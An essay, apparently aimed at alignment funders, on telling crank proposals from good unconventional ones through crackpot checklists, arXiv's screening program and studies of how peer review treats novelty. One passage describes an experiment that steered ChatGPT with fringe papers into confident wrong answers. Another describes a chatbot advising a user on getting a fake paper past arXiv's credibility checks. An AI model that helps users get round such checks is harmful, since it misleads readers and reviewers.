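In a 1953 lecture, *Colloquium on Pathological Science*, the chemist Irving Langmuir described several episodes in which trained physicists and biologists fooled themselves into measuring things that weren't there. The Longest Now's *The Six Symptoms of Pathological Science, by Irving Langmuir* (2012) reproduces his list, most of which concerns the content of the claims. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause doesn't produce a bigger one. The effect stays close to the limit of what instruments can detect, yet its discoverers claim great accuracy. They propose theories that contradict experience and answer criticism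 with improvised excuses. Support rises to about half of the field and then fades.

Several of these symptoms fit cold fusion, but they also fit some good science. In the comments on Skepticblog (2012), one reader points out that relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted experience too. Another quotes a published objection that Langmuir never tried to show that his symptoms are always present in bad science or that any of them is enough to diagnose it. The last symptom takes years to appear, so it doesn't help a funder.

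In 1998 the mathematical physicist John Baez published *The Crackpot Index*, a half-joking scoring system. It lists 36 ways to earn points, from 1 for a statement that is widely agreed to be false to 50 for a revolutionary theory with no testable predictions. Roughly a third of the items concern content. Everyone starts at −5. An amateur who opens by saying he has worked on his theory for twelve years, stresses that he did it alone and mentions that he went to college would gain 30 points and finish on 25. A fluent professional whose theory contains one fatal contradiction would gain 3 points for it and finish on −2. The index is partly a joke, so its exact weights shouldn't be taken seriously, but a reviewer who works by general impression may be using similar ones.

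Caldwell's *The PrimePages' Crackpot index* adapts the idea for a mailing list about prime numbers and also gives credit for signs of reasonableness. It subtracts 5 crackpot points for each refereed publication an author has in a related area. This rule is sensible for a mailing list, but it doesn't help find outsiders.

In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. The first sign in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system of professional mathematicians. Aaronson says this alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though it would also catch two distinguished researchers he names. Most of his other signs concern content rather than presentation. One is that the argument would prove too much, as when an alleged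 proof that one logic problem is hard works equally well for a simpler problem that computers solve easily. Another is that the argument conflicts with a known impossibility result and the authors never mention it. The sign he finds most decisive, and hardest to apply, is that the techniques look too weak for the problem.

Experts can disagree about signs like that. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime, and their proof was correct. One commenter on Aaronson's post thought the paper showed three of the ten signs, including the weak techniques. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it, which nobody had tried earlier because researchers had only recently begun to take the relevant approach seriously. A less expert reader might have sided with the commenter.

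Gruenberger (1962), in *A Measure for Crackpots*, drew up an earlier checklist of 13 criteria at the RAND Corporation and applied it to a recognised scientist, a discredited crackpot and the advocates of extrasensory perception. This was only a partial test, because he already knew which was which.

| Checklist | Signs of manner | Tests of content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Contempt for colleagues, talk of conspiracy, attacks on big names | Hardly any | Cases he collected |
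| Langmuir | Improvised excuses | Effect at the limit of detection and unrelated to the strength of its cause | Cases he selected |
| Gruenberger | Paranoia, lack of humility, obsession with money | Public verification, controlled experiments, predictions | His own scoring of three groups |
| Baez | Capitals, misspelt names, comparisons with Galileo | Contradictions, undefined terms, no testable predictions | Nobody has calibrated the points |
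| Aaronson | No TeX, pages of textbook material, philosophical claims | Proves too much, ignores impossibility results, has no new idea | His own experience |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these lists properly, by having people score a mix of papers without knowing how each one turned out. The closest thing to published error rates comes from a computer program written for another purpose.

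### How arXiv's subject sorter came to find fringe papers

arXiv is the server where most physicists post their papers before a journal has reviewed them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991. Volunteer moderators sort the submissions into subjects and turn away the few that no competent editor would send to a reviewer. To save them time, Ginsparg wrote a program that guessed the subject of each paper. He described what happened next to the sociologist Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*.

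The first part of the program looks at technical words. From papers that moderators have already sorted, it learns how often each word occurs in each subject, and then it scores a new paper against every subject:

$$P(\text{subject} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{subject}) \times \prod_i P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{subject})$$

This is Bayes' rule with the simplifying assumption that words occur independently of one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "horizon" makes up 0.2% of the technical words in gravity papers and 0.001% in superconductor papers, and that "cuprate" has the reverse pattern. A paper that uses "horizon" twice scores 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 in a million, as a gravity paper and far less as a superconductor paper, so the program classifies it as gravity. A paper that uses each word once scores 0.002 × 0.00001, or 2 in a hundred million, for both subjects. It fits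 both equally badly, with a score 200 times lower than the first paper's score for gravity.

The program sometimes failed to place a paper in any subject, and when Ginsparg looked at those papers, he found that they were fringe physics. He was surprised that a program for sorting papers by subject seemed to be detecting quality.

The second part of the program counts only the most common words, such as "the", "of" and "and". In any large body of text, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Papers deviate slightly from this pattern, depending on their subject and the author's native language. Ginsparg used principal component analysis to reduce hundreds of these deviations to a few numbers that he could plot. Physics papers formed one cluster and computer science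 papers another, while fringe papers tended to lie outside the clusters. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that he had built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering" by accident. The method apparently works because people who train in a field pick up its use of small words, which outsiders don't reproduce.

The program only flags a paper, and a person then decides what to do with it. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports that arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions in the year to July 2015 and rejected 537, just under 1%. The program had flagged 88% of the rejected submissions it could process, and 91% of the papers that moderators moved to "general physics", a category that many physicists regard as a dumping ground.

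The 88% figure probably overstates how well the program performs. arXiv normally posts unflagged papers without further review, so many of the bad papers the program misses are never rejected and don't lower the figure. Moderators also see the program's output before they decide, and their decisions help train it, so their decisions and its output are not independent.

The published figures also don't include how many acceptable papers the program flagged. Because so few submissions are bad, this number could be large even if the program is good. If it flagged just 3% of the acceptable papers, that would be about 1,650 papers, three times the number of rejected ones.

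One pattern it detects is a mixture of subjects. Ginsparg mentions authors who combine two fields "willy-nilly", but the program can't detect whether they had a good reason. Since a few unusual pairings in an otherwise conventional paper can be a good sign, such a filter might flag some of the applications a funder most wants to find. That does no harm if the person who takes the second look is fair.

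Nautilus reports that two students of the Geneva physicist Nicolas Gisin, both from outside the usual circle of black hole researchers, wrote a paper arguing that nothing can fall into a black hole. arXiv's screening program flagged the paper, and a moderator rejected it after several months, although *Physics Letters A* later published it. Ginsparg thought the work contained elementary errors, so it isn't clear that arXiv lost anything. The physicist Lee Smolin says he knows of three good papers by professional physicists, some of them tenured, that arXiv excluded or challenged.

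Reyes-Galindo also interviewed a physicist, given the pseudonym Sisyphus, who had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities and spent some 35 years applying an unfashionable kind of mathematics to particle theory. arXiv rejected one of his papers because he had been writing papers of that sort for decades. This reason concerned his career, so arXiv could have given it just as easily if the paper had been right.

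### Discredited papers that pass the filter

Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo wanted to know whether the program could recognise another kind of paper, competent work by trained physicists that specialists no longer take seriously. They picked four examples from fields that Collins and Reyes-Galindo knew first-hand.

The filter did not flag the 1996 paper by Joseph Weber and a colleague, which reported a link between bursts of gamma rays and pulses in Weber's gravitational-wave detectors. Weber had founded the field, but most researchers in it had stopped believing his detections by about 1975. The result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but Collins could not find anyone in the field who had read the paper.

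A 1989 paper reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had picked up gravitational waves from an exploding star. By the accepted theory of those detectors, the star would have had to turn 2,400 times the mass of the sun into energy. The program didn't flag this paper as fringe either, though it would have marked it for a second look to decide which category it belonged in.

The third paper, from 1978, is about the pressure of sound waves. Reyes-Galindo once cited it in good faith, but a referee told him it belonged to a "silly polemic" and he should cite something else. The filter would have accepted it as normal. The last paper, from 2015, reopened an old argument about measuring the Casimir force, a small quantum attraction between surfaces. A specialist called work of this type technically correct but stale. Collins and colleagues report no filter result for this paper.

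The program therefore recognised none of the three papers for which there is a result. It reads only the text, which had nothing wrong with it. Physicists ignored these papers because they knew the history of the argument and the reputations of the people in it, which authors rarely write down. Citation counts didn't help much either. By 2015 Weber's paper had 8 citations on Google Scholar, the supernova paper 67 and the paper on sound 93, while Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on autism and the measles vaccine had 2,142.

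Three papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose them because they expected the filter to miss them. The poor reputation of the 1978 paper rests on a single referee. It would be unfair to call this a failure of arXiv, which only screens for whether a paper would interest a research community. But a funder who relied on a similar program would pass discredited insiders and question sound outsiders.

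A reviewer can learn a paper's reputation by asking somebody in the field. Collins and colleagues describe how Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, skipped this step in 1999 when he urged members of parliament to read the scientific literature on the internet about the dangers of the HIV drug AZT. The papers were real, and some of their authors had once been leaders in the field, but specialists no longer believed the papers' claims. By one estimate, this led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

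Collins and colleagues stress that a bad reputation isn't proof of error. Physicians once thought they knew that the stomach had no bacteria. When a specialist says that nobody takes an idea seriously any more, a reviewer looking for neglected work should ask whether people dropped it because of an experiment, an argument or just a loss of interest.

### What fringe science looks like as a group

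Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, tried to improve on the checklists by studying how fringe physicists work together. Bartlett interviewed 17 of them and attended three of their conferences. A database of dissident scientists listed 2,290 people with an average age of 65. Many of the conference speakers were engineers, and at one conference Bartlett, at 37, was the youngest presenter. Some people there blamed their rejections on a Jewish conspiracy, something none of the mainstream physicists the researchers asked had come across in their own work.

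Age and profession would be bad criteria for a grant, and the study doesn't propose them. Its main criterion comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote of a tension in science between respect for what a field has agreed on and individual originality. Ordinary scientists feel both, but many fringe scientists recognise only originality, which the study calls "pathological individualism". One group, the Natural Philosophy Alliance, accepts no authority in science except logic and data, although nobody can do research without trusting other people's measurements. Its members mostly promoted their own theories, agreed on little except that the mainstream was wrong, and split into two organisations in 2014.

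Other warning signs are that a group exists mainly to oppose an accepted theory, wants to change what counts as evidence, breaks basic norms of honesty, or is really writing for the public. The study also lists claims that the field has stopped discussing, but is less critical of them because the people who make them may be doing careful experiments.

The list does not include working alone. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and never sent the proof to a journal, but he posted it on arXiv, where other mathematicians could check it, and they did. Being well organised doesn't make a group right, either. The Thunderbolts Project, which holds that electricity rather than gravity shapes the universe, has a shared theory and a joint experiment, for which a private foundation offered $2.2 million.

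These criteria need care in alignment, where respectable agendas often begin by rejecting the methods of the large AI companies. Saying that the usual training methods will fail on very capable systems is not a sign that an applicant is a crank. Drawing on Collins and colleagues, a reviewer can ask whether the applicant lets other people's results count against the theory. Only one item in Baez's index covers this behaviour directly, by giving 5 points for sticking to a false statement after careful correction. That item comes closest to the definition of a crank, but it scores the same as a word in capitals.

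The philosopher Gradowski (2024) argues in *Fringe Theories* that intolerance of fringe ideas harms science, because people dismissed many theories that are now mainstream and so delayed important research. Those cases are real, but we remember them because the theories succeeded. Carl Sagan made a similar point when he said that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. The successes are a good reason to give a strange proposal ten minutes of fair attention, but they only weakly support funding it.

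### When a chatbot supplies the manners

Ginsparg's filter worked because outsiders could not easily imitate the way scientists write, but chatbots now make this easy. Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot on his phone how to publicise a new theory of the universe, though he had no theory. Singh (2025) reports that the chatbot took less than five minutes to write an abstract and a complete paper, with figures and references, and to explain how to submit it to arXiv. It also recommended registering with an institutional email address, since arXiv treats that as a mark of credibility.

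arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and its rejection rate has climbed steeply since 2023. The increase comes mainly from new authors. Ginsparg told Singh that each paragraph of such a paper can look reasonable, and that a reader notices the missing steps only by following the argument. He suspects that good prose could even become a bad sign. A common fault is a grand claim in the abstract that the conclusion never returns to. That gives reviewers a quick test of content, because they can read the first page and the last page together and see whether the second delivers what the first promised.

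On 31 October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting surveys and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This could affect alignment research more than most fields, because a new agenda often starts as a position paper. A funder looking for outsiders probably won't find their first papers on arXiv.

Since July 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv have also risked a one-year suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv's scientific director requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Some suspended authors can return only with work that has passed peer review, and this restriction typically lasts for three submissions.

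Punishing people for invented references is reasonable, and a funder can easily do a similar check by looking up three references from each application. But this check detects carelessness, so a crank who reads through the chatbot's output before sending it will pass, while a good researcher in a hurry may fail. Detection software helps only temporarily because AI tools and their users keep adapting to it, as the scientific director told CERN Courier.

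An experiment at Cardiff University shows how convincing the prose can be. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) took ten papers from viXra, a server that accepts almost anything, on the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. They did the same with ten papers on gravitational waves. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and they didn't have to retrain the model.

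Two physicists then marked the answers for correctness. On the fine structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT mostly scored between 7 and 9 out of 10, while the altered version scored 0 or 1 on most questions. Both versions wrote fluent, detailed answers, and Collins and colleagues see no reason why a non-specialist would doubt either. They did not test this, though it is the part that matters most to a grant panel. An applicant who gives a chatbot only his own theory and asks for help with a proposal is creating much the same conditions as the experiment.

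Some applicants are sincere and don't realize that this has happened. LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears, now has advice for people who believe that a chatbot has helped them make a scientific breakthrough. According to this advice, the typical breakthrough of this kind isn't real, though no one can rule out a real one in advance. That seems like the right attitude for a funder too.

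The same tools also help people whom reviewers used to judge unfairly by their style. A researcher with poor English, or an amateur with a sound idea, can now write in the style of the field. Reviewers can no longer use style as a signal, which makes their work harder but makes things somewhat easier for good outsiders, unless more funders follow Project Tailwind and reject everything that reads as if a chatbot wrote it.

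### Claims that somebody can check

A test of content works best when its result doesn't depend on who the author is, and in mathematics this is now possible. In his ten signs, written in 2008, Aaronson anticipated the objection that authors could write their proofs in a form that a computer can check. He compared this objection to telling an emergency room that everyone should have worn a seat belt, and a commenter asked whether writing such a proof was even an option for a serious modern problem.

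In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read all those lines or judge Alpöge or Claude, so the same file would have passed if an unknown amateur had submitted it.

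Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. That is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on what the statement means, but it is less reassuring in alignment. An applicant could submit a valid proof that an AI system never does anything harmful, but define "harmful" as a list of five actions the system can't take anyway. The reviewer can leave the steps of the proof to Lean and spend the time checking the definitions.

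Empirical claims can be nearly as easy to check if they concern models that anyone can download. Most interpretability researchers have assumed that individual neurons in a neural network mix unrelated concepts, so they built elaborate tools to separate those concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

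A sceptical reviewer could test a claim like this in a few days. Suppose the reviewer picks 50 neurons at random, collects the passages of text that activate each one most strongly in each direction, and asks two people whether the passages have one thing in common. If the 90% figure is right, about 45 of the neurons should pass, give or take 2. If only half of all neurons have one main function, about 25 should pass, give or take 3 or 4, so even a sample this small would distinguish the two possibilities.

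The hard part is deciding what counts as one job. A generous judge will find a theme in almost any set of passages, so the reviewer should mix in sets drawn from several neurons and see how many of those pass too. Anthropic researchers, working separately, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata's claim went against the standard view, but it was a percentage for a model that anyone can download, so others can check it.

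Most alignment claims are hard to check. Many concern systems that don't exist yet, or depend on words like "values" and "understanding" that nobody has defined well enough to measure. A reviewer can still ask for something smaller that can be checked. Suppose a proposal says that AI systems will stay safe if developers give them "moral coherence". The reviewer could ask for a test that would let two strangers agree on which of two small models has more of it. For a theoretical agenda, the reviewer could ask for a toy case, worked out in full, where the new method gives a different answer from the usual one.

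The reviewer can also ask what stopped earlier attempts and how this one gets past the obstacle. At a reader's suggestion, Aaronson added the lack of such a discussion to his list as an eleventh sign. This question suits alignment well because the obstacles are often known results. For example, someone who proposes to verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs should address Rice's theorem. The author should also be able to name a result that would make them give up the idea.

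Chatbots can produce plausible answers to all of these questions, so it helps to reply with one specific objection. A good outsider may concede the point, show that the reviewer misunderstood, or change the plan. A crank will typically restate the theory at greater length. This test can fail, since stubborn people are sometimes right, but it checks directly for the trait that defines a crank, and an amateur can pass it as easily as a professor.

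### Sixty cranks and six good outsiders

An illustration with invented numbers shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. A funder receives 300 applications. Sixty come from cranks, 6 are unusual but good, and the other 234 are ordinary. A filter based on manner flags 69 of them:

| | Applications | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cranks** | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| **Unusual but good** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
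| **Ordinary** | 234 | 12 | 222 |
| **All** | 300 | 69 | 231 |

By the usual standards this is an excellent filter. It catches 90% of the cranks and classifies 279 of the 300 applications (93%) correctly. But if the funder rejects everything it flags, they will also reject three of the six good applications that are unusual. These three mistakes barely lower the overall accuracy because they are such a small share of the 300 applications.

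Unusual good work is also more common among the flagged applications, where it makes up 3 of 69 (4.3%), than among the unflagged ones, where it makes up 3 of 231 (1.3%).

If someone who knows the field takes a ten-minute second look at each of the 69 flagged applications, the work takes about 12 hours. Suppose a full review takes two hours. Without a filter, the 54 cranks in the pile would have taken 108 hours to review, so the funder still saves more than 96 hours. The person taking the second look will also make mistakes. If they rescue only two of the three good applications and let five cranks through, fully reviewing those five takes another 10 hours, and the funder ends up with five of the six good applications instead of three.

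Ten minutes is enough to find the central claim, compare the abstract with the conclusion, look up a few references and check whether the author has noticed the most obvious objection. The reviewer should do this before looking at the author's name or reading any cover letter, where most signs of the author's manner appear. An application that passes gets the same full review as the others, with no bonus for having been flagged.

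Now suppose the cranks start using chatbots, and the filter flags only 24 of the 60. The second look then covers only 39 applications and takes six and a half hours, but 36 cranks reach full review and take up 72 hours. The filter and second look together save about 41 hours instead of 96. A funder could instead give all 300 applications the ten-minute look, which would take 50 hours. That is less than the 72 hours needed to fully review the unflagged cranks, and good applicants' chances would no longer depend on how they write.

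## How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Many scientists expect strange proposals that survive screening to do badly in full review. The complaint that peer review punishes risk-taking appears everywhere from tweets to congressional testimony (Azoulay 2023, *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*). If the complaint is right, strange directions are more likely than ordinary ones to be wrongly neglected, and funders should correct for that. Studies that have tested the complaint have reached conflicting conclusions.

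### An experiment with 150 medical proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their test inside a real grant competition. An American medical school wanted to give out $1 million for research on a disease of the hormone system. The researchers split the competition into two stages and studied the first, in which individual scientists sent in short proposals for new hypotheses and approaches. Twelve winners would each get $2,500 and a better chance of a grant in the second stage. Scientists submitted 150 proposals, 72 of them from the host university.

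The judges were 142 of the university's medical researchers, with an average of 101 publications each. Roughly a third had published on the disease, another third had not, but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research. This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The judges didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging.

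To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard list that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. A typical proposal got 12 keywords, which make 66 pairs. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs not found on any article in PubMed, a database of about 22 million medical papers. Novelty scores ranged from 0 to 0.47.

Boudreau and colleagues used the same keywords to measure intellectual distance, or how far a reviewer's expertise lies from a proposal's content. They compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's past papers, using the cosine similarity that Wang and colleagues applied to journals, and ranked the results from closest to most distant.

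The judges who knew a topic best gave the lowest scores. Judges whose expertise was furthest from the topic scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest judges did (0.86 or 1.10, depending on the controls), and scores rose linearly with distance. Because proposals went to judges at random, distance must have caused the difference. Some of the judges must have been wrong, since a proposal's quality doesn't depend on who reads it. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more, and that most of the extra things they notice are flaws.

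Professional jealousy explains the data poorly. Jealous experts should be especially hard on work very close to their own, or on novel work that threatens it, and neither pattern appeared. However, these reviewers could not see applicants' names. An earlier study of panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where reviewers know who is applying, found that applicants who cited panel members were more likely to win funding. In a field as small as alignment, reviewers can often guess the author, so experts whose own work is close to a proposal may be harsher or kinder than those whose work is further from it.

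More novel proposals also scored lower. The estimated difference between the least and the most novel was 2.67 points out of 10, after adjustments for the author's record, the topic, the length and several other features. Almost all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

This estimate is less reliable than the one for distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It uses only the 689 scores for proposals from the host university, because the researchers lacked background data on the other authors. Those scores cover at most 72 proposals, and novelty varies only between proposals, so the effective sample is small. Before adjustments, the correlation between novelty and score was −0.03.

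The same team had published a working paper on these data four years earlier. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) made the novelty penalty their main result, and described it differently:

| | 2012 working paper | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| **Main finding** | A penalty for novelty | Harsher scores from close experts, then a penalty for novelty |
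| **Scores behind the novelty estimate** | All 2,130 | 689 |
| **Shape** | A nearly straight decline | A rise at first, then a fall in the most novel fifth |
| **Cost of one standard deviation of novelty** | 0.24 points | About 0.8 points |

(The last figure is 2.67 multiplied by 0.29, the standard deviation of the percentile scale that the article uses.)

In the 2012 version, any increase in novelty counts against a proposal, while in the 2016 version, moderate novelty does not. The difference matters to applicants, but it isn't obvious which estimate to prefer, because the 2012 one uses more proposals and the 2016 one uses better controls.

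The 2012 penalty would move a typical proposal down by about 7 places out of 150. This is a small effect compared with chance. After allowing for differences between proposals and for strict and lenient judges, single scores still varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, seven times the 0.24-point penalty. Averaging scores from enough judges would reduce this random variation, but not a penalty that all the judges share. The penalty appeared even though the call for proposals had encouraged "out of the box" ideas, which gave the judges reason to think that the university wanted novelty.

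### Risk at the National Institutes of Health

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) uses a much larger set of real decisions, on whether to renew R01 grants. The R01 is the standard NIH grant for a scientist with an independent laboratory. When it runs out, the scientist can apply for a renewal, and a panel of experts scores the application. The data cover 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, of which 45% led to a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at renewals because the NIH does not release the applications it turns down.

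They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that came out of each grant, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The figures are percentage points of renewal:

| Measure of risk | How they calculated it | Riskiest against safest | Safest against the middle | Riskiest against the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme outcomes** | Gap in citations between the grant's best and worst papers | −9.5 | +5.1 | −4.4 |
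| **Disruption** | Score of the grant's most disruptive paper | −11.1 | +8.9 | −2.2 |
| **Pivoting** | Share of keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | −6.9 | +4.1 | −2.8 |
| **Standing out** | Share of keyword pairs that no one else funded through the same panel and institute that year had proposed | −4.0 | +2.7 | −1.3 |

The four gaps are declines of about 21%, 24%, 15% and 10% relative to typical renewal rates. They appeared across the NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over the 35 years.

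On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the safest grants doing unusually well. For disruption, the share is 80%, and the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those just below them. So it is at least as accurate to say that NIH panels reward safe work as to say that they punish risky work.

Novelty had the opposite effect from risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty by counting the keyword pairs in its papers that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Grants with more of these pairs were renewed more often, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. A new idea can carry little risk if it is easy to test, as the claim about stomach bacteria was. By contrast, Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours grow blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists followed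 it up for more than a decade.

Of the four measures of risk, "standing out" comes closest to strangeness, and it had the smallest penalty.

These findings all infer a grant's risk from its results. The first measure counts a grant as risky if one of its papers flopped, so a panel may have marked the grant down for the weak paper rather than for its risk. When Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of the papers, some of the penalties shrank, but all four remained. They describe their results as correlations and do not claim that risk caused the refusals. They also think the real penalty could be larger, because the riskiest applicants may never have won a first grant and so would be missing from the data.

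### Journals that prefer novel papers

For *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained journals' files on rejected papers, which few researchers get to see. The data cover 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* from 2013 to 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. The researchers measured novelty with the Uzzi score, which is based on unusual pairs of journals in the reference list.

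The most novel fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, where the average rate was 32%. Conventionality helped more. Papers whose references were mostly ordinary pairings had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth, so the safest approach was again to write a mostly conventional paper with a few unusual sources. The editors of *Cell*, however, preferred less conventional papers.

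Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel, and 14.5 points more often at *Cell*. The outside reviewers were close to neutral overall, though those for the physics journals leaned towards novel papers. Among papers that reviewers liked equally well, editors again favoured the most novel, which had a 7-point advantage, or 18 points at *Cell*.

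Teplitskiy and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for conservatism, that novel work divides reviewers and cautious editors then reject it. They found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, which contradicts this explanation. Boudreau and colleagues had found the same for grant proposals.

Manuscripts did fare worse when their novelty came from drawing on a wide range of journals for their length. Each standard deviation increase in that range was associated with a 4.6 percentage point lower chance of acceptance. Someone who combines alignment with one other field may therefore have a better chance than someone who combines it with six.

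The study's weakness is that it omits rejected papers that no journal ever published, because Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version to calculate novelty. At *Cell* they failed to trace 46% of the rejected manuscripts but only 5% of the accepted ones, and for the physics journals they could use fewer than one submission in six. If the strangest rejected papers were the least likely to be published elsewhere, the measured acceptance rate for novel work is too high. The researchers got consistent results when they checked a subset of *Cell* papers using the originally submitted versions, but all of those papers had also been published somewhere.

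Journals may also take longer to process papers that are more novel. *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study in which Liang, Mao and Li found this pattern in about 700,000 publications.

### Fourteen papers that three journals turned down

People who think reviewers miss the best work often cite a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues, who followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and 757 of the rejected papers later appeared elsewhere. The 14 most cited papers had all been rejected, 12 of them by editors without peer review.

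The three journals rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, but they also rejected 92% of all the papers that were eventually published. If they had chosen their 62 papers at random, they would still have missed all 14 about one time in three. This is too little evidence to conclude that the journals avoided the very best papers, though they showed no skill at picking them. They did show skill below that level, since accepted papers had more citations on average than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review had more than those that editors rejected at once.

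The study also didn't measure strangeness. Stats Guy's blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that citations don't measure how radical a paper is. The 14 papers could have made large, useful contributions and still been entirely conventional.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers' judgments contain useful information. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that manuscripts rejected by one journal later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes Card and DellaVigna's finding that, even among papers economics journals rejected, the ones reviewers had liked better later received more citations. A funder who ignored reviewers in order to fund strange ideas would lose that information.

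### Machine-learning conferences

Alignment researchers who publish formally often do so at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, which have also rejected well-known papers. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, lists several examples. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR at first rejected Adam, now one of the most widely used training methods. NeurIPS rejected a paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety training of language models before it won a best paper award at ICLR in 2025 with essentially the same contributions.

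Like the stories of ridiculed geniuses, these examples are selected for success, and they leave out the bad papers that the conferences rightly rejected. Adam's rejection is also weak evidence of prejudice against strange ideas, because Adam was a refinement of existing optimisers.

The reviews themselves are more informative, and ICLR publishes them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) extracts remarks about novelty from reviews for the 2026 conference. One reviewer praised a paper for being unlike most ICLR papers of recent years, "especially with its use of historical archival data". Another faulted an object-detection system for combining four existing models without any new way of learning. An ICLR reviewer may see only a combination of existing methods in a paper that rates as novel on the Uzzi score.

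It is less clear how consistently reviewers apply such standards. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) call novelty assessment central to peer review but understudied. They built an AI system to help with it, and its conclusions about 182 ICLR submissions agreed with those of human reviewers 75% of the time. This shows that reviewers' judgments of novelty are partly predictable, but not whether they are right or whether reviewers reject good papers for being too strange.

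### Why the studies disagree

The medical judges read plans, while the journal editors read finished papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this difference could explain much of the conflict, and draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers like results that change their minds. A result can only do that if reviewers doubted the idea beforehand, and a plan has no results to overcome their doubt.

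A fair-minded reviewer can reject a surprising idea as a proposal but favor it as a finished paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks a surprising idea has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth 10 points if it were, while an ordinary idea has an 80% chance and would be worth 2. Their expected values are 1.0 and 1.6, so the reviewer picks the ordinary proposal. Both teams then do the work and get good results, which leave the reviewer 90% sure of the surprising idea and 95% sure of the ordinary one. The expected values are now 9.0 and 1.9, so the reviewer prefers the surprising paper.

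Applicants for NIH renewals propose new work but can also point to several years of results, which may be why novelty helped their applications.

Si and colleagues' first study doesn't fit so well, because its reviewers preferred the proposals they found novel, even though nobody had carried out the projects yet. The projects were small, so reviewers risked little by favoring a bold one. The reviewers also scored novelty themselves, and may have rated ideas as more original because they liked them.

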